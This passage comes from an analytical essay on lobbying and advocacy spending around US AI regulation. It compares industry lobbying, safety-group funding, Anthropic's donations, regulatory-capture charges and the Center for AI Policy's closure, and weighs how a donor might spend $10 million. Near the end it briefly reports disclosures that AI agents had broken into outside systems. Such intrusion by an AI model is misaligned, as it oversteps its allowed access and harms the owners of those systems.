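Apart from ByteDance and TikTok, these companies paid for 324 lobbyists, including 111 for Alphabet. Amazon, which isn't in the table, spent $17.89 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, compared with Alphabet's $13.1 million.

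Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million for the same three companies. POGO may have counted outside firms' fees twice, since the companies' own totals normally include them, so its growth rate is more reliable than its dollar totals.

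These totals cover lobbying on every subject, so none of them is the cost of fighting AI safety rules. Meta, for example, was also lobbying on child safety online. By Bloomberg Government's count, lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but even that figure must include money for other subjects.

Some of the industry's best access would also add little or nothing to its lobbying totals. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* cites a report that Andreessen's firm helped guide officials on what to put in Trump's order against state AI laws. The nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, which Andreessen helps fund, held a reception for Republican senators' chiefs of staff.

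### What the safety groups have

The safety groups' finances are harder to follow because American nonprofits often publish their tax returns a year or more late, and most can leave out their donors' names. Some funders announce their grants, though, and some groups name their backers.

| Group | Main work | Known funders |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal policy, from present harms to catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
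| Encode | State and federal bills, including SB 1047 | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Chip security and other national security questions, and SB 1047 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| ControlAI | Briefing British and American legislators, with the aim of prohibiting superintelligence | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns and grants in several countries | Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum |

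A handful of rich people pay for much of the AI safety field. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's. The Future of Life Institute has substantial funds because of Vitalik Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency gift, which was worth over $600 million on paper.

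Among AI safety advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation had the largest team in 2025. Former staff at another group guessed that direct advocacy received roughly $20 million a year, or 2 to 3 percent of all spending on AI safety, and that three to five people did governance research for every advocate. They based this on published grants and said it was very rough.

That guess is already out of date. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs, said at the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it another $20 million in July. The organisation was less than a year old and had raised about five times what the whole field was supposedly spending each year. Much of that money went into elections, though, and the older groups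 may not have received any of it.

### Why "safety against industry" is too simple

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is no longer true. Anthropic outspent both OpenAI and Nvidia on lobbying in the second quarter, and its subjects included AI safety standards and export controls. Nvidia was lobbying to sell chips to China while Anthropic was lobbying for tighter limits on such sales, yet POGO adds their spending together. (POGO does note that companies' positions differ.)

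The two election networks are also closer on policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both support some safeguards and more protection for children online. Leading the Future supports the final, weaker version of New York's RAISE Act, although it spent about $8 million against the assemblyman who wrote the stronger version. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, opposes federal preemption of state laws now but told CNBC it would be natural if Washington adopted a comprehensive approach.

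The disagreement is therefore mainly about what a federal law must contain before it can replace state laws. The contents matter because a federal duty to publish a safety plan and a federal power to stop a release could each count as a "national framework".

Safety groups disagree about which policies they want. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, while others would accept disclosure and testing. Legislators therefore hear different requests from safety advocates, and more money for all of these groups wouldn't change that.

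#### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Journalists assumed the first gift would pay for election advertising. In the spring, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred this use. Neither organization had disclosed the restriction before Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from contributing to federal campaigns.

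The confusion over Anthropic's role had probably helped Public First. Candidates who believed that Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable companies, was behind the group had less reason to fear Leading the Future. Transformer suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money, since its super PACs had reported spending only $3.48 million. That worry proved wrong when the super PACs spent $15 million on a single House primary.

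The restriction may also achieve less than it seems to. US tax law lets a nonprofit of this kind take part in elections as long as that isn't its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Suppose the nonprofit's only money is $30 million from other donors, which it would like to spend on elections. It can spend just under $15 million that way. If a company then gives $20 million for public education only, total spending rises to $50 million and the limit to almost $25 million. The nonprofit can now spend up to $10 million more of the other donors' money on elections, even though none of the company's money goes to them.

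This matters only if the limit constrains Public First Action's spending, and nobody outside the group knows whether it does. The boundary between political and other spending is also vague. The group ran an advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like" Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards. Transformer notes that this doesn't necessarily count as political activity, because the advertisement doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

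### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, controls its own regulation. In the New York Post story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of using safety to freeze out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told the Post that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. He also blamed the company for much of the wave of state regulation.

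Campaign Legal Center makes a broader complaint. It treats Anthropic and OpenAI as part of a small group of corporations and investors whose money drowns out ordinary voters, even when that money supports stronger safeguards.

Donors to AI safety advocacy have also faced criticism. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for advisers in congressional offices and agencies that worked on AI, through a fellowship programme. Critics pointed to the organisation's personal and financial ties with the industry. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company. The donors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

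Anthropic replied to Sacks that it had supported exempting small companies. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups have little to fear from them. This addresses only the claim about small rivals. Anthropic was already publishing a safety plan when it endorsed the law, which requires one, so complying cost it less than it would cost a large competitor without a plan. The maximum fine is $1 million, so this advantage can't have been large.

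The suspicion is more reasonable for export controls. Tighter limits on chip sales to China slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and probably leave more chips for American buyers like Anthropic. The policy may still be right, but Anthropic's support is weak evidence that it is.

It is harder to say who would gain from the company's current proposals. Anthropic (2026), announcing the July gift, called for independent testing, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A power to block models would first affect the companies with the most capable ones, including Anthropic. But a company with a large legal and testing staff could get through an approval process more easily than a challenger, and the process would slow anyone trying to catch up. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that action was urgent because its own model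 had found thousands of serious software flaws, which was a real warning and also good advertising.

A simple capture theory does not easily explain the donors' behavior. Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, also backs ControlAI, which wants to prohibit what Anthropic is trying to build. If ControlAI succeeded, his shares would lose much of their value. The theory that donors with AI investments won't pay for strong advocacy fits better with what happened to the Center for AI Policy, but only partly explains it.

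### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It wanted Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced AI models and to create an office that could block a model if its audit was inadequate. In the spring of 2025, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal saying the group would have to close within 30 days without new funding, but it didn't raise enough. CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* lists what the staff finished in their last normal week, including an estimate of what their proposed law would cost to implement.

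In less than two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices with about six full-time staff on average, or roughly 35 meetings a year for each employee. It also held 20 events and produced 14 research papers and a complete draft law. Green-Lowe says that staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. Many of them had never heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

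A small budget can buy access, at least to staff. This agrees with the CREDO experiment, in which 43 percent of the offices that thought they would be meeting ordinary constituents still offered a meeting. Green-Lowe concedes that junior staff will see almost anyone once or twice, but says that CAIP met repeatedly with legislative directors and committee lawyers, some of whom came back for advice.

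The results are much more modest. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, for instance to give a safety office more power or to protect the financial independence of safety officials. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe reasonably blames an unusually unproductive Congress, but most bills fail in any Congress. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed, later sent AI companies a letter that echoed its candidate questionnaire.

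CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. The bill was relevant to AI safety because AI could one day help someone design a dangerous sequence. It had little obvious opposition, but nobody else in a field with hundreds of researchers had told Congress in writing that they wanted it. Lorenz found that committees favour bills with varied supporters, so a few more signatures might have helped, and signing would have taken an organisation perhaps a day of work.

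Green-Lowe was asking for money when he described these achievements, and nobody knows what the three offices would have done without CAIP. Funders also had reasons to hesitate. Most of the original volunteers left after the first professional hires, the director spent much of his time raising money until late 2024, and the group only reached its full staff of ten in January 2025. Former staff later said it had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. Some funders feared that clumsy advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue, and CAIP's request for federal power to block products was an obvious reason for concern.

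Still, CAIP ran out of money at a terrible time, the same spring that the House passed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. A year later, Congress was considering whole AI frameworks, and House committees approved 11 AI bills in one summer. Staff who had spent two years getting to know the people drafting those bills would have been more useful in 2026 than ever before. A funder who judged CAIP by the laws it had helped pass by 2025 was using a test that most successful campaigns would fail at the same age.

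### Would more money help?

CAIP's history supports the argument that an advocacy group needs enough money to maintain a minimum presence before its other assets matter. Officials can't rely on a group that might close next month, and drafting a bill is slow. Advocates also need to keep paying staff after a bill passes, because opponents can still get it changed. Companies kept lobbying on the RAISE Act for six months after New York's legislature passed it, and Governor Hochul signed a much weaker law.

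In Tullock's contest model, extra spending also raises the chance of winning more for the side that spends less. Each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending, so safety groups that spend $10 million against the companies' $100 million win 9 percent of the time. Another $10 million raises that to 17 percent. If the groups already matched the companies at $100 million, another $10 million would add only about 2 points.

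Extra spending by the companies cancels this gain only if it is very large. If they respond with $10 million of their own, the groups still win 15 percent of the time. To push the groups back to 9 percent, the companies would have to spend another $100 million. This gives the side with less money a reason to spend more, though no real legislature works exactly like this model.

The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that safety groups gained more from a backlash against industry spending than they lost by provoking more of it, at least in a year when the public was on their side. Former members of Congress set up Public First to counter Leading the Future. Public First Action then raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, when Alex Bores lost his primary, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. The money didn't come from Anthropic's second gift, which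 arrived three weeks later. The industry network cut back after the primaries, and Greg Brockman stopped giving. Lobbying totals kept rising, but Steinhauser attributes that to public demand for regulation, not to safety groups' money.

Diminishing returns are a better reason for caution. In Kang's estimates for energy policy, spending $10 million to support one proposal raises its chances by about 0.07 percentage points. Spending $500,000 on each of 20 proposals raises each one's chances by about 0.03 points, or 0.6 points in all. The second plan achieves about eight times as much, if there are 20 proposals worth supporting. The estimates come from another industry in 2007 and 2008, and this calculation applies the model to sums outside the range it was built on, but the general lesson is that most of a large budget for one bill is wasted.

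If spending $10 million raises a law's chance of passing by just 0.07 percentage points, it breaks even when the law is worth $14 billion to the public. A law that cut the chance of a $14 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth that much. Nearly every campaign looks worthwhile to anyone who takes such a disaster seriously, so this kind of calculation can't help a donor choose between campaigns. But if a badly run campaign lowers the chance of passing a $14 billion law by 0.07 points, the public can expect to lose about $10 million, on top of what the campaign cost.

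Anthropic's money would most likely hurt AI safety advocates by making people trust them less. After the company's second gift, the New York Post could describe calls for AI safeguards as one company's influence campaign, and any group that takes the money will have to defend doing so. How much this hurts is unclear. Hochul signed the RAISE Act two months after Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and nothing published by Congress or the White House shows that the accusation changed a decision. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Senators usually fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, so more lobbying money would probably have made no difference to those attempts.

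### Five uses for another $10 million

Suppose a donor wants to give $10 million to AI safety advocacy and doesn't mind which kind. The staffing figures below are based on a cost of $200,000 a year for each full-time post, including overheads.

| Use | What $10 million buys | How it would work | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | About 15 months of lobbying on Anthropic's scale | Meetings with senior officials | Clients pay heavily for connections, but effects on laws are tiny | Buying access with nothing useful to offer |
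| Policy staff and fellowships | 50 years of one person's work | Drafts, analysis and testing knowledge for short-staffed offices | Legislatures with less staff adopt more outside bills | Charges of donor influence |
| State work | Three people in each of five states for over three years | Passing laws where few votes are needed | Safety laws in California and New York | Governors weaken them or Congress overrides them |
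| Public campaigns | Two thirds of one current national project | Making voters contact their legislators | Experiments on calls and emails, but advertising fades | Making safety a partisan issue |
| Elections | Two thirds of what Public First's network spent on Bores | Electing allies and reassuring others | Small effects, mostly in primaries | Losing in public |

Policy staff and state work look like the best of the five. Much of the evidence for policy staff comes from Hertel-Fernandez's study of business-written bills, but the mechanism doesn't depend on business writing the bill. A fellow works for an official and is supposed to give neutral advice, while an advocate openly seeks a particular law. A donor who pays for both should keep them clearly separate, because officials who see fellows as undercover advocates will stop trusting them.

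The safety side has had its clearest results in state law. The Secure AI Project, a small group that works on state bills, co-sponsored SB 53 and helped the legislators who wrote the RAISE Act. Its lobbyists had to persuade two legislatures and two governors rather than 60 senators. But both governors weakened the original proposals, and Congress may still override what remains. Safety groups should therefore spend part of any budget for state work on stopping preemption in Washington, where they would have the advantage of defending existing law.

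Hiring well-connected lobbyists makes the most sense after an advocacy group has policy staff, because former aides can get a draft in front of a committee lawyer, but somebody has to write it. ControlAI has shown that little-known advocates can win substantial political support by asking for it. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed its statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. These signatures are far from a law, but ministers can see from them who might vote for one.

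Public campaigns are the hardest to judge. Public First Action is spending $15 million to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Targeting them makes sense because a cause that only one party supports can't get 60 votes in the Senate. But most Americans already want more regulation, so there may be few minds left to change. Advocates still need people who will phone their representatives about it, and Bergan's experiments suggest that a few dozen calls at the right moment are enough in a state legislature. An organiser with a list of volunteers in 30 districts could achieve more than a month of television advertising.

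Public attention also comes from events that no campaign pays for. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction that went viral. At the end of the month, chief executives signed Trump's accord. Other events came in between, including disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems, so the accord can't be attributed to the resignation alone. But the resignation cost donors nothing, and a $10 million advertising campaign would have struggled to match it.

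Elections are the lowest priority for a gift of this size. In Manhattan, the network spent $15 million on a race that ended in a narrow loss to a candidate who also supported AI regulation. Small gifts to existing allies are a better bet. The first candidates Public First supported included Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned the deal on the ten-year ban, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who favours tighter chip controls. Thanking a Republican who took a risk may encourage others to take one, and it costs much less than defeating a candidate.

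This order assumes that good people are available to hire, and CAIP's troubles make that doubtful. If experienced advocates are scarcer than money, the next $10 million will mostly raise the salaries of the same few people. Training newcomers would then do more good, though they would need several years to become useful.
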